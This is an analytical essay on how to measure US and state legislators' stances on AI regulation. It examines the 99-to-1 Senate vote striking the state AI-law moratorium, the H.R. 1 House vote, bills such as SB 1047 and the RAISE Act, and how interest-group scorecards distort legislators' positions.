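The moratorium's path through the Senate explains why the vote of July 1, 2025 is not Congress's clearest statement on AI, although it looks like one.

The House version prohibited states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years, with some exceptions. The Markup cited a count by Stanford researchers of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016. In California alone, the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals. But the Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, and the Byrd Rule bars such bills from including provisions that don't directly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to funding. Under the first Senate version, states that regulated AI would lose access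 to a $42 billion broadband fund. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz later narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI, though opponents argued that the text still put the larger fund at risk.

A few days before the vote, the outcome looked close, and nobody was predicting that the amendment would get 99 votes. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported on June 27 that most of the 47 Democrats appeared ready to remove the provision, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans would have to join them. Josh Hawley had vowed to strip it out, and Rand Paul said he would support an amendment. Hours before the vote, News From The States named Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson as likely opponents too. If every Democrat had joined those four, the amendment would have had 51 votes.

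Cruz tried to save the provision by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its loudest critics. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on imitations of artists' voices. On the evening of June 30, Blackburn pulled out, saying in a statement that the text could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to strike the whole section.

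Cruz withdrew the compromise, urged the Senate to remove the moratorium, and then voted to remove it himself, though he had not changed his mind about the policy. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that he thought the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He blamed the defeat on outside interests and on people who "hated the moratorium", including, he said, China and California's governor.

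Other supporters of the moratorium most likely voted with him because it had already lost. A no vote would not have saved it, and would have put a senator on record against 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and a group of bereaved parents. It was after four in the morning, Republican leaders were trying to hold together support for the tax bill, and the Senate had taken at least 45 votes in that session, by the Daily Caller News Foundation's count. The switch is unsurprising in these circumstances, but this explanation doesn't rest on testimony from the senators who switched, and some of them may really have changed their minds.

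The one no vote is no easier to interpret. Thom Tillis opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not run again, which he said left him free to vote as he saw fit. A measure based only on this roll call would classify Tillis as the Senate's only supporter of preemption and Cruz as an opponent. Republicans' statements and actions before the evening of June 30 are much better evidence of their positions. Hawley and Paul, for example, opposed the moratorium while it could still have passed.

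### How much one vote can change an estimate

A small calculation shows why near-unanimous votes are weak evidence of a senator's position. Suppose a researcher classifies senators' support for binding duties as low, middle or high and, before looking at any votes, considers each level equally likely for a given senator. If the senator then votes yes on a measure, the researcher multiplies the starting probability of each level by the chance that a senator at that level would vote yes, then rescales the three results to add up to 100%. The chances below are invented for illustration.

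| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the vote | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a yes, near-unanimous vote | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Probability after that yes | 33.1% | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Chance of a yes, contested vote | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Probability after that yes | 13% | 33% | 53% |

The researcher learns almost nothing from the near-unanimous vote, but after the contested one, high support is four times as likely as low support. It would take about ninety independent near-unanimous votes to shift the odds between low and high support as far as one contested vote does.

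A rare no vote looks more informative, but how much more depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. On the same numbers, the chances of a no are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, so a no vote raises the probability of low support to 57%. If every senator had an extra one-percentage-point chance of voting no for an unrelated reason, such as a budget dispute, that figure would fall to 46%. Tillis may well have had such a reason.

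The calculation also shows that a close vote can provide no information about members' positions on AI if members at all three levels would have voted as they did for other reasons. The House vote on H.R. 1 was an example.

### H.R. 1 and the groups that scored it

H.R. 1 included the moratorium when it passed the House by a single vote. Before the 2026 midterms, the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action published *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, which treats the 215 yes votes as votes against local control of AI data centres. It names Republicans who were campaigning for such control, including Ashley Hinson, the party's Senate nominee in Iowa, who had told an interviewer that decisions about data centres "are best decided at the local level".

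This reading depends on two inferences. The first is that the moratorium covered data centres, which its text never mentioned. Center for American Progress Action points out that the bill's definition of an AI system included "hardware" and that the bill exempted state laws that made zoning and permitting easier, an exemption that would make little sense if the moratorium covered only software. The National Conference of State Legislatures had also warned in May 2025 that the moratorium would cover data centres, well before they became a campaign issue. The inference is reasonable, though a court might have disagreed.

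The second inference, that members who voted for the bill supported the clause, is much weaker. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and later said that she hadn't known about the clause. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," MeriTalk quotes her as saying. According to the Washington Examiner, she told followers on X that she would have voted no had she known, which would have defeated the bill, since it passed by one vote. The claim was convenient for her, but she went on to campaign against the moratorium, which makes it easier to believe. Other members may have missed the clause too. In the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, complained that the ban was "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill".

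The no votes are just as hard to use. All 212 Democrats who cast a vote opposed a bill that cut taxes and health spending. A Democrat who privately favoured a single national rule for AI would have voted no as well.

Heritage Action, the advocacy partner of the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted support for the same bill in a member's favour. This does not contradict the Foundation's opposition to the moratorium, which the Associated Press reported, because the Senate removed the moratorium before the votes on which Heritage Action made recommendations. Heritage Action's *Key Votes* lists a "yes" recommendation to House members on July 3, 2025, for the Senate's amended text. Its recommendation to senators was dated June 30, when the moratorium was still in the bill, but the Senate struck it before voting on passage. The scorecard that Heritage Action (2026) released the following March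 again counted passage of the bill as a conservative achievement. Center for American Progress Action scored an earlier version, the House text of May 22.

So one group could truthfully call a Republican who voted yes in both May and July an enemy of local control, and the other could truthfully call the same member a good conservative, but neither label would establish what the member thought about AI. The vote totals suggest that the moratorium changed few votes. The bill got 215 votes in the House with the moratorium and 218 without it. The comparison is rough because the Senate had also changed other parts of the bill.

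Center for American Progress Action can fairly reply that legislators are responsible for everything in the bills they pass. A voter may reasonably blame Hinson for a clause that would have bound Iowa, whether or not she had read it. But that is a judgement about responsibility, while a measure of stance has to establish what the member publicly supported, which a vote on a whole package rarely does.

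One House vote did isolate the moratorium. During the Energy and Commerce markup, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove it and leave the rest of the bill alone. The amendment failed 24 to 29, and the committee published how each member voted. This vote is better evidence on preemption than the floor vote, and it covers about fifty members. But the committee's Republicans were also protecting a bill their leaders badly wanted, and because almost everyone voted with their party, the vote doesn't help distinguish one Republican from another.

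### Votes in Sacramento, Albany and Strasbourg

Congress hasn't voted on whether to put legal duties on developers of advanced models, but legislators elsewhere have. The tallies below are from votes on such bills.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2024 | European Parliament, AI Act | 523–46, 49 abstentions |
| May 21, 2024 | California Senate, SB 1047 | 32–1 |
| August 28, 2024 | California Assembly, SB 1047 | 48–16 |
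| June 12, 2025 | New York Senate, RAISE Act | 58–1 |
| June 12, 2025 | New York Assembly, RAISE Act | 119–22 |
| September 13, 2025 | California Senate, SB 53, final vote | 29–8 |

SB 1047 is the most useful of these for measuring stance. To prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. These requirements fit the definition of binding duties almost exactly. The bill became more contested after it passed the Senate in May with one vote against, and much of the AI industry had lobbied against it by the time the Assembly voted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

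The Assembly has 80 members, so 16 of them did not vote. A California bill needs a majority of the whole membership to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but gives an opponent less to quote. Some of the 16 may have been absent, but coding them all as missing would probably still hide some opposition.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, is less demanding than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Opposing SB 1047 but backing SB 53 therefore shows something about how far a legislator is willing to go that neither vote would show alone. For New York's RAISE Act, a score should refer to the text that legislators passed in June 2025, since that is what they voted on. That text was stricter than the final law, because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The Senate's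 58 to 1 vote for the bill must have included most of its Republicans, so support for imposing duties on frontier developers did not follow party lines, at least in this state legislature.

The European Parliament's vote on the AI Act is closer to the vote on H.R. 1. The Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but it also covers facial recognition, hiring software, medical devices and much else. An MEP could have voted for it because of any of these, or against it because of the cost to small firms.

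State votes don't directly fill the gap for Congress, because different legislators cast them, but they provide a record for any state legislator who later joins Congress. They can also help test a method of rating legislators from their statements alone. Coders could rate California legislators this way, and a researcher could check the ratings against the votes on SB 1047.

### Why other votes never happen

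A proposal gets a recorded vote only after a series of choices, and most AI proposals drop out early. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber by August 2026. In early September, House Republicans expected to take up only must-pass bills, according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that later that month a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. The House instead left early and was not due back until after the midterms, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. The AI-related bill that did get a vote that week dealt with electricity costs, and almost everyone could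 support it.

Party leaders' control over scheduling affects which kinds of votes are recorded as well as how many. Leaders dislike votes that divide their own members, so they tend to bring up bills that nearly everyone supports or that unite their party against the other. Republican leaders, for example, have the least reason to schedule a vote that would separate members who are cautious about AI from those who are enthusiastic about it.

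Budget reconciliation is a partial exception, and it is why the 99-to-1 vote took place. During the long series of amendment votes on a budget bill, the minority can force votes on questions that the majority leader would rather avoid. CFO Dive reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said his party would use the 2025 session "to put Republicans on the record". This process let opponents of the moratorium get a separate vote on it in the Senate, whereas the full House never voted on it alone. Even so, the Republicans avoided a divided vote by abandoning the provision.

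Other AI proposals are added to bills that Congress considers essential. In July 2026, sources expected the Senate's amended version of the annual defence bill to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, a third bill on chip technology, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had already added a requirement that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another attempt to use the defence bill for AI policy.

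That month, Senate Democrats blocked the bill because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). A program that collected every vote on bills mentioning AI would have counted those Democrats as opponents of chip controls. The House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), and that roll call is no easier to use.

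Political scientists have studied a narrower form of the problem, in which a legislature decides a question but doesn't record who voted which way. *Off the Record* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2006) compared a full year of recorded and unrecorded votes in the European Parliament. At the time, members decided most questions by a show of hands or an unrecorded electronic vote, but a party group or enough members could request a roll call. The roll calls were not a random sample of votes. Some party groups requested them much more than others, some subjects were over-represented, and non-binding resolutions took up a disproportionate share compared with legislation. A researcher relying on the public record would therefore have given too much weight to position-taking relative to lawmaking.

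The reasons for requesting a roll call also affect the record. A party can look more united than it is if its leaders requested the vote to enforce discipline among their own members, or more divided than it usually is if a rival requested the vote to expose a split. The Parliament has since required roll calls on final legislative votes, so every MEP's position on the AI Act is public, but a final vote on a compromise text is often less informative than the earlier votes on amendments.

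Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, asked whether this was peculiar to Europe. They catalogued the voting rules of 145 legislative chambers and found that roll calls were usually discretionary, meaning that somebody had to choose to hold one. Their data on how often chambers use roll calls did not support the idea that few votes go unrecorded where roll calls are easy to demand. Using a mathematical model, they also found that even when members request roll calls mostly to publicize their positions, the recorded votes are generally an unrepresentative sample.

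These studies don't show which way the record on AI is skewed, and they apply imperfectly to Congress. On the House or Senate floor, where members can demand a recorded vote, unrecorded votes are a smaller problem than questions that never come to a vote. The frontier bills of 2026 never received a vote, so there is none for a statistical adjustment to recover. The research applies more directly to committees, where the Whitesides amendment passed without a record of how each member voted.

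The new majority in January 2027 will change which questions come to a vote. Democratic leaders may be less willing than Republicans were to bring up a bill that overrides state laws, and more willing to bring up one that puts duties on developers. But Democrats are divided on frontier regulation too. In August 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. To protect their members, the new leaders may wait for a bill that unites the party. If Trump opposes that bill, many Republicans will have a reason to vote no that has little to do with AI. The result could be a party-line vote that provides as little information about individual members as the vote on H.R. 1 did.

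In the Senate, a frontier bill will probably still need sixty votes to end debate, so the first recorded vote may be on procedure. If Trump vetoed a bill, the Constitution would require a roll call on any attempt to override him. Scores from before and after January would still not be directly comparable. A Republican who looked moderate in 2026 because no vote had divided the party could look hostile to regulation in 2027 after three roll calls, without having changed position.

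## How interest-group scorecards distort positions

The effect of three roll calls on a legislator's rating depends on how the interest group converts votes into a score. Suppose a group scores ten votes, and a member agrees with it on six, disagrees on two and misses two. If the group ignores absences, the member gets six out of eight, or 75. If it counts absences as failures to support the group, the member gets 60. If it ignores absences but counts one of the disagreements twice, the score is six out of nine, or 67. Counting one of the agreements twice instead gives seven out of nine, or 78. The same record can therefore produce four different scores even when the list of votes stays the same.

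The Club for Growth Foundation's *2025 Congressional Scorecard* uses several of these options. The Foundation is part of the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, less spending and less regulation. It scored 19 of the 362 House votes and 17 of the 659 Senate votes it examined from 2025. Each vote gets points based on its importance, but the scorecard doesn't list the points, so outsiders can't recompute a score. The Foundation leaves out absences unless it thinks a member's position was clear anyway, and it doesn't score members who missed too many votes. When it can, the Club sends congressional offices a "key vote" alert before a vote it cares about, but the Foundation may also score votes that had no alert.

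Heritage Action's scorecard combines votes and cosponsorships. By March 2026 the group had issued twelve key votes and eight key cosponsorships for the current Congress, and it told members that they could raise their scores by cosponsoring the eight bills. If all twenty acts counted equally, a member who had sided with the group on six votes and cosponsored none of the bills would have a score of 30. Cosponsoring all eight would raise that score to 70 without any change in the member's votes.

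Absences can matter a lot even when a group leaves them out of the score, because the score then rests on fewer votes. National Journal magazine named John Kerry the Senate's "top liberal" for 2003 based on 62 roll calls, but Kerry was running for president and had missed 60% of them. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *“The Most Liberal Senator”?*, calculated that after allowing for the resulting uncertainty, the probability that he was the most liberal senator was only 0.30. In the next presidential race, according to PolitiFact, Barack Obama missed 33 of the magazine's 99 votes, and John McCain missed so many that the magazine gave him no overall rating. Any senator who spends 2027 campaigning for president may likewise miss many of the first votes on frontier AI.

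### Artificial extremism

A group can count every vote correctly and still make members look more extreme than they are. To see how, suppose that members' positions on an issue run from 0 to 1, that 1 is the position the group likes best, and that members vote purely according to position. Each vote has a cutpoint, the place on the scale where members switch from voting against the group to voting with it. A member agrees with the group on every vote whose cutpoint lies below the member's own position. For a member at position x, then:

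score = 100 × (number of cutpoints below x) ÷ (number of scored votes)

The gap between two members' scores is the percentage of cutpoints that lie between them, regardless of how far apart their positions are. Voteview's *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting* has an example with six legislators on a line and one cutpoint between each pair of neighbours. A group that favoured a yes on all five votes would score the six at 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0. Neighbours would be 20 points apart whether they agreed about almost everything or disagreed widely.

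The scores below are for six imaginary members and three imaginary sets of ten votes. Within each set, the cutpoints are equally far apart.

| Member's position | Cutpoints from 0.05 to 0.95 | Cutpoints from 0.41 to 0.59 | Cutpoints from 0.52 to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

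When the cutpoints cover the whole scale, the scores are close to the true positions. When the cutpoints all lie near the middle, the members at 0.44 and 0.56 score 20 and 80, even though their positions are close. The members at 0.7 and 0.9 are further apart but get the same score. Between the lowest and highest cutpoints, a move of 0.01 along the scale changes the score by about five points instead of one, and outside that range it doesn't change the score at all.

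According to Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues in *The R2 = .93* (1999), James Snyder argued in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) that groups avoid lopsided votes, and that their ratings therefore "will exaggerate the degree of extremism in the distribution of legislators' ideal points". A lopsided vote has its cutpoint near one end of the scale, so leaving such votes out removes the information that would separate a moderate supporter from a fervent one.

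The Club for Growth Foundation's House scores for 2025 look much like the middle column. Of the 432 members it scored, 41 tied at 100 and 78 tied at 0. Only Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, scored between 42 and 72. Some of that gap is real, since few members of the current House are near the middle on taxes and spending. But readers can't tell from the scores how much is real, because a cluster of votes with cutpoints between the parties would have produced a similar gap in a much less divided House.

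The formula also treats all votes against the group's position as if they came from the same side. Senator Rand Paul has a lifetime score of 95 from the Club for Growth Foundation but got 69 in 2025, below the majority leader, John Thune, and most other Republicans. Paul opposed H.R. 1, the big tax and spending bill, because of the debt it would add, and his no vote counted against him as much as the same vote counted against Bernie Sanders. On an AI scorecard that used this formula, a senator who voted against a testing requirement because it was too weak would get the same mark as one who wanted no requirement.

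### How groups choose votes

The usual explanation for groups' choice of votes is that they issue ratings to identify friends and expose enemies. Brunell and his co-authors take this from Linda Fowler, who studied how groups picked votes in the early 1980s and concluded that the net effect was "a picture of Congress that is quite polarized". According to Kisaalita's dissertation (2020), Fowler also found that concentrating on prominent roll calls tilted the ratings towards a small set of issues.

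Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court in April 2017 shows what a group can leave out of its scorecard. Kisaalita's *Pick Your Poison* recounts four Senate roll calls. A motion to end debate got 55 of the 60 votes it needed. Republicans then changed the rules to require only a simple majority, in a party-line vote of 52 to 48. The Senate ended debate by 55 to 45 and confirmed Gorsuch by 54 to 45. Three Democrats from Republican-leaning states, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, voted with the Republicans on everything except the rule change.

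The American Conservative Union (ACU), which rates members on how conservative they are, scored only one of the four Gorsuch votes, the rule change. For the year, it gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0 out of 21 and Manchin 8%, and put all three in its "Coalition of the Radical Left", a category for members scoring 10% or less. If it had also scored the other three Gorsuch votes, Heitkamp and Donnelly would have agreed with it on three of 24 votes, or 12.5%, and would not have been in that category.

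The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, got 48%, 40 points below Manchin, and nobody scored between them. On DW-NOMINATE, a widely used set of ideal points estimated from roll calls, Manchin was 0.053 from Collins and 0.707 from the most liberal Democrat, on a scale from −1 to 1. DW-NOMINATE has its own faults, but it is hard to defend a scorecard that places Manchin far closer to the left of his party than to Collins.

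The ACU said it chose votes to reflect "the ideological distinctions among our elected officials". Kisaalita suspects other motives, including helping candidates in elections and pressing reluctant members to vote the group's way. *More Than a Score* (Charnock 2018) provides historical support for this from the archives of the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action, the two groups that turned voting records into percentages. Both wanted more sharply divided parties and used the scores to reward loyal members of their preferred party and discourage its outliers. Political scientists later used the same scores to document polarization.

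Charnock's notes describe an older and even less subtle case from 1938, when Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union campaign organisation, published a scorecard of votes and then graded about 80 House members A or D. Some members with an A had voted with the League six times out of twelve, while some with a D had done so seven times. The grades depended mainly on whether the member had supported a single bill on wages and hours.

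Groups that cover one issue may also have too few votes on it. Kisaalita examined ratings by the National Education Association, a teachers' union, and found that they included votes that weren't strictly about education. The ratings mostly followed the ordinary liberal-conservative order. But votes that outside experts classified as education votes produced much the same order, so a better selection might not have helped. An AI group short of votes would be tempted to add votes on chips, electricity or the budget, and its ratings would probably follow party even more closely than the union's did.

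The choice of issues can also shift the scores of a whole group of members at once. Representatives Mike Levin, Greg Stanton and Salud Carbajal, all Democrats, have lifetime scores of 6 or 7 from the Club for Growth Foundation, but each scored 28 in 2025. Their scores probably rose because the foundation scored a different mix of issues, not because all three came to favor free markets more in the same year. Four of the nineteen House votes it scored in 2025 concerned digital assets, an issue on which many Democrats side with the industry.

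A scorecard can also distort positions by leaving votes out. The Club for Growth Foundation scored passage of H.R. 1 and an amendment to it from Collins that would have raised the top income tax rate to help pay for rural health care. It did not score the 99-to-1 vote that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed each other in the fight that led to that vote, both scored 100. The scores may fairly summarize their records on taxes and regulation, but someone who used them to guess the two senators' views on AI would have missed the dispute.

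### Separating friends and lumping enemies

Two groups with opposite aims can rate legislators in nearly reverse order and still disagree about where individuals stand. Brunell and colleagues compared the ADA's scores with the ACU's from 1971 to 1996. The correlation was −0.93 in the Senate and −0.92 in the House, so members whom one group rated highly were nearly always rated poorly by the other. Yet the groups scored almost entirely different votes. In 1995, only one of the ADA's 20 Senate votes was also on the ACU's list.

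Brunell and his co-authors looked at the members each group rated lowest. If the ratings were mirror images, a House member with a 0 from the ACU should have had a 100 from the ADA. Of the 1,031 ACU zeros in the data, only 18.5% came with a perfect ADA score, and only 44% with an ADA score of 90 or more. In the other direction, 30% of the members with a 0 from the ADA had a perfect ACU score. Each group therefore gave the same score to opponents whom the other group rated differently.

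The right-hand column of the earlier table shows how this can happen. If a group chooses votes that are demanding from its own point of view, their cutpoints all lie on its side of the scale. The group learns a lot about how its friends differ, but everyone on the other side gets a zero. The middle column shows a different distortion, in which friends tie as well, and a real scorecard can have some of both.

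The evidence is stronger for the ADA than for the ACU. House Republicans' ADA scores averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 18.7, while Democrats' averaged 63.8 with a standard deviation of 28.1, which fits the theory well. But ACU scores were slightly more spread out for House Democrats (24.2) than for Republicans (21.8), the reverse of what the theory predicts. The paper relies instead on the sharper peak near zero in Democrats' scores.

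Anyone measuring positions on AI needs to know who made a rating before using it to compare members. A rating from an AI safety group may be quite good at distinguishing a strong supporter of regulation from a lukewarm one but useless for distinguishing between two opponents, one of whom might be persuadable. A rating from an industry group would have the opposite weakness. Using both would help, as long as the two groups don't just score the same party-line votes.

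### Does the distortion matter?

Some political scientists think critics exaggerate the problem. Keith Krehbiel examined Snyder's model in 1994, and *Single-Dimension Senatorial Scorecards* (Smith and Ruiz, 2015) reports that he found the bias small and unlikely to lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Krehbiel wanted to know whether congressional committees are unrepresentative of the whole chamber, which involves comparing groups of members. Errors can cancel out in such comparisons. The six members in the table average 50 whether the votes are evenly spread or near the middle, although individual scores move by as much as 30 points. This averaging doesn't help a voter or donor who wants to know about one legislator.

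Smith and Ruiz object for a different reason, arguing that Congress really is polarized. They collected Senate ratings from nine groups for 2007 to 2012, covering taxes, civil liberties, the environment, labour and religious values. Nearly all correlated very highly with each other and with DW-NOMINATE, and party accounted for almost all of the variation in them. The US Chamber of Commerce's ratings were a partial exception, with correlations of around 0.8. The correlation between DW-NOMINATE and ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, strengthened from −0.65 in the Senate of 1979–80 to −0.92 in 2007–12.

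Their evidence does show that senators' votes on different issues have come to follow the same party line. But scores can correlate highly with true positions and still misstate the distances between legislators. In the table, the middle column's scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the true positions, even though they put two legislators with similar positions 60 points apart. On a new issue like AI, the differences that matter are also mostly within each party, and these contribute little to the overall correlation.

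Using ratings in a regression can give badly wrong results, particularly when a researcher wants to separate the effect of party from the effect of a member's own position. Suppose that each member's chance of signing a letter about AI equals their position on the scale, so the member at 0.1 has a 10% chance. Party itself has no effect, but the three lower members happen to be Republicans and the three upper ones Democrats. A researcher who doesn't know the true positions uses the scores from the middle column instead, and looks for the formula that best predicts the chance of signing from score and party.

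Within each party, a 20-point difference in score goes with a difference of 24 percentage points in the chance of signing. At that rate, the 60-point gap between the members at 0.44 and 0.56 should produce a difference of 72 percentage points. The actual difference is 12, so the formula assigns an effect of −60 percentage points to being a Democrat. The researcher would wrongly conclude that Democrats are much less willing to sign than Republicans with the same views. With the evenly spread votes, the same calculation gives an effect of −8 percentage points, much closer to the true value of zero.

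*Interest Group Ratings and Regression Inconsistency* (2001) analyses this problem in general. It finds that when a regression includes both a rating and party, even the sign of the estimated party effect is unreliable. It also rejects Brunell and his co-authors' proposal to use one group's rating to correct the errors in another's. In their data on party loyalty, this correction increased the estimated effect of ideology by nearly 11%. But it works only if the two ratings' errors are unrelated, and both sets of errors come from the same process of compressing positions into percentages.

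### How members react to being scored

A group that announces its key votes in advance hopes to affect how members vote. Martin Frost, a former Democratic congressman, told PolitiFact that such announcements were "meant to be a threat". If the threats work, a member's rating partly measures the group's influence over that member.

*Scoring the Senate* (Roberts and Bell 2008) provides the best evidence that scoring alerts sometimes work. It found that party leaders in the Senate generally got the results they wanted on roll calls, but that some senators defected from their party's position when particular groups had announced that they would score the vote. This doesn't quite prove that the announcements caused the defections. Groups presumably announce the votes they care most about, and a senator may care about the same votes for the same reasons, or may be hearing from the group's members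 at home anyway. Still, if alerts never had any effect, it is hard to see why groups would send them or why offices would pay attention to them.

Congressional offices pay attention to scorecards. NOTUS's *Heritage Action Scorecards Used to Strike Fear in Republicans. Not Anymore*, written while Trump was out of office, quotes a Heritage Action spokesperson who said that congressional staff still asked which votes the group planned to score. Some called in frustration because their bosses had missed a vote that would have raised their scores. In the 2010s, Republicans who went against a key vote could expect a flood of calls from activists and, occasionally, a primary challenger. Dave Brat, who defeated House Majority Leader Eric Cantor in a 2014 primary, gave Cantor's 52% score as one of his reasons for running.

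The same article reports that much of this power was gone. A former Heritage official said that a bad score no longer mattered much if Trump liked the member. Representative Mike Kelly, a Trump ally, had fallen from 96% in the previous session to 49% and said that he didn't follow the scores. Josh Hawley, who had the only perfect score in the Senate, was proud of it but said, "I know I've never changed my vote based on a score." None of these people is neutral, since Heritage Action wants to seem influential and legislators don't want to seem obedient. But the decline is believable because several Republicans who were friendly to the group described it.

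A vote cast under pressure is still evidence of a member's stance, because a stance is a public position whatever the reason for it. But the vote is a poorer guide to what the member will do without that pressure. If a senator voted for mandatory AI testing only after a safety group announced that it would score the vote, they might well vote to weaken the testing in an unannounced amendment six months later. Anyone using scored votes should therefore record which ones the group announced beforehand, and check whether members voted differently on similar questions that it hadn't announced. The cosponsorships that Heritage Action scores deserve particular caution, since a member can sign on to a bill specifically to improve a low score.

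### Repairs, and what they can do with three votes

Several methods correct the distortions when there are many votes. Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, developed a way to make ratings follow legislators' underlying preferences more closely. In computer simulations, where he knew the true preferences, the adjusted ratings did better than the raw ones, and he then adjusted the ADA's historical scores. In the table, all ten cutpoints lie between 0.41 and 0.59, so anyone who knew this could tell that members scoring 20 and 80 were close together. But no adjustment can use those votes to separate the members at 0.7 and 0.9, because they voted identically.

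Interest groups score different votes each year, so a member's score can change even when their position doesn't. If a group picks votes on which fewer members agree with it, scores fall across the board, and the gaps between members' scores can also widen or narrow. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 1999) estimates how far the scale has shifted and stretched in each year and chamber, then converts every score to common units, much as an inflation index does for prices. The corrected Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) scores show the average member becoming more liberal between 1947 and 1994, then more conservative. *Revisiting Adjusted ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007* later extended the series.

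Kelly's fall from 96% to 49% needs such a correction before anyone treats it as a change in views. The Club for Growth Foundation warns readers not to compare House and Senate scores directly, but its lifetime score is a simple average of annual scores, so members who served in different years may have different lifetime scores only because the lists of votes differed. The index shifts and stretches the whole scale, so it can't restore differences between members that a particular set of votes hid.

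Groups could also publish a rule for choosing votes before the votes take place, which would stop them from picking votes after seeing who looks good. Kisaalita found that random samples of 25 recent roll calls reproduced the ordering of members from the full record, so a general-purpose group could choose its votes at random. Another option is to look for votes that split each party, since these show differences within parties that party-line votes don't.

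If a group scores only three AI votes, the possible scores are 0, 33, 67 and 100, and a member who misses one vote can get only 0, 50 or 100. Chance also has a large effect. Suppose a member would agree with the group on 60% of AI votes in the long run, with each vote independent of the others. The probability of agreeing on all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and the probability of agreeing on none is about 6%. This fairly moderate supporter therefore has about a 28% chance of scoring either 100 or 0. With 20 votes, that chance would be well under one in ten thousand.

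The distortion is worse with the actual votes. Suppose the group scored members for opposing H.R. 1 in May 2025, supporting export controls on remote computing, and supporting the bill on data centres' electricity costs. Among members who voted on all three, nearly every Democrat would score 100 and nearly every Republican 67. The entire difference would come from H.R. 1, and the meaning of that vote for AI is disputed. If the group dropped it, nearly everyone in both parties would score 100.

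Cutpoint adjustment can't correct a score like this. The two near-unanimous votes have cutpoints beyond almost every member, and locating the cutpoint of H.R. 1 would require other evidence about where members stand on AI, which is what the group was trying to measure. An index across years requires a series of scores for the same members, which doesn't exist, and random selection requires a large pool of votes. Looking for votes that split each party is still good advice, but Congress hasn't yet held such a floor vote on AI.

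Publishing a rule for selecting votes is the only repair an interest group can make that works immediately. To fit the definition of stance used here, the rule might include only votes whose main effect would be to create, strengthen, weaken or remove binding duties on frontier developers. At the end of 2026, no floor votes in Congress would qualify, so the group would have to publish no vote-based score for any federal legislator, which would disappoint its supporters. But it could still score California's legislators on SB 1047, and it could apply the same rule if Congress voted on a frontier bill in 2027.

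### The case for scorecards

Much of this criticism assumes that a scorecard is meant to measure members' positions. A group can reply that it is only reporting how often each member voted the way the group wanted. On that reading, artificial extremism isn't an error. A senator who opposed the group on all ten of the votes it cared about should score 0, even if the senator holds more moderate views on ten other questions. The group's supporters may well want this information. Recent Congresses have averaged almost 600 roll calls a year, by Kisaalita's count, and few voters will read through them all.

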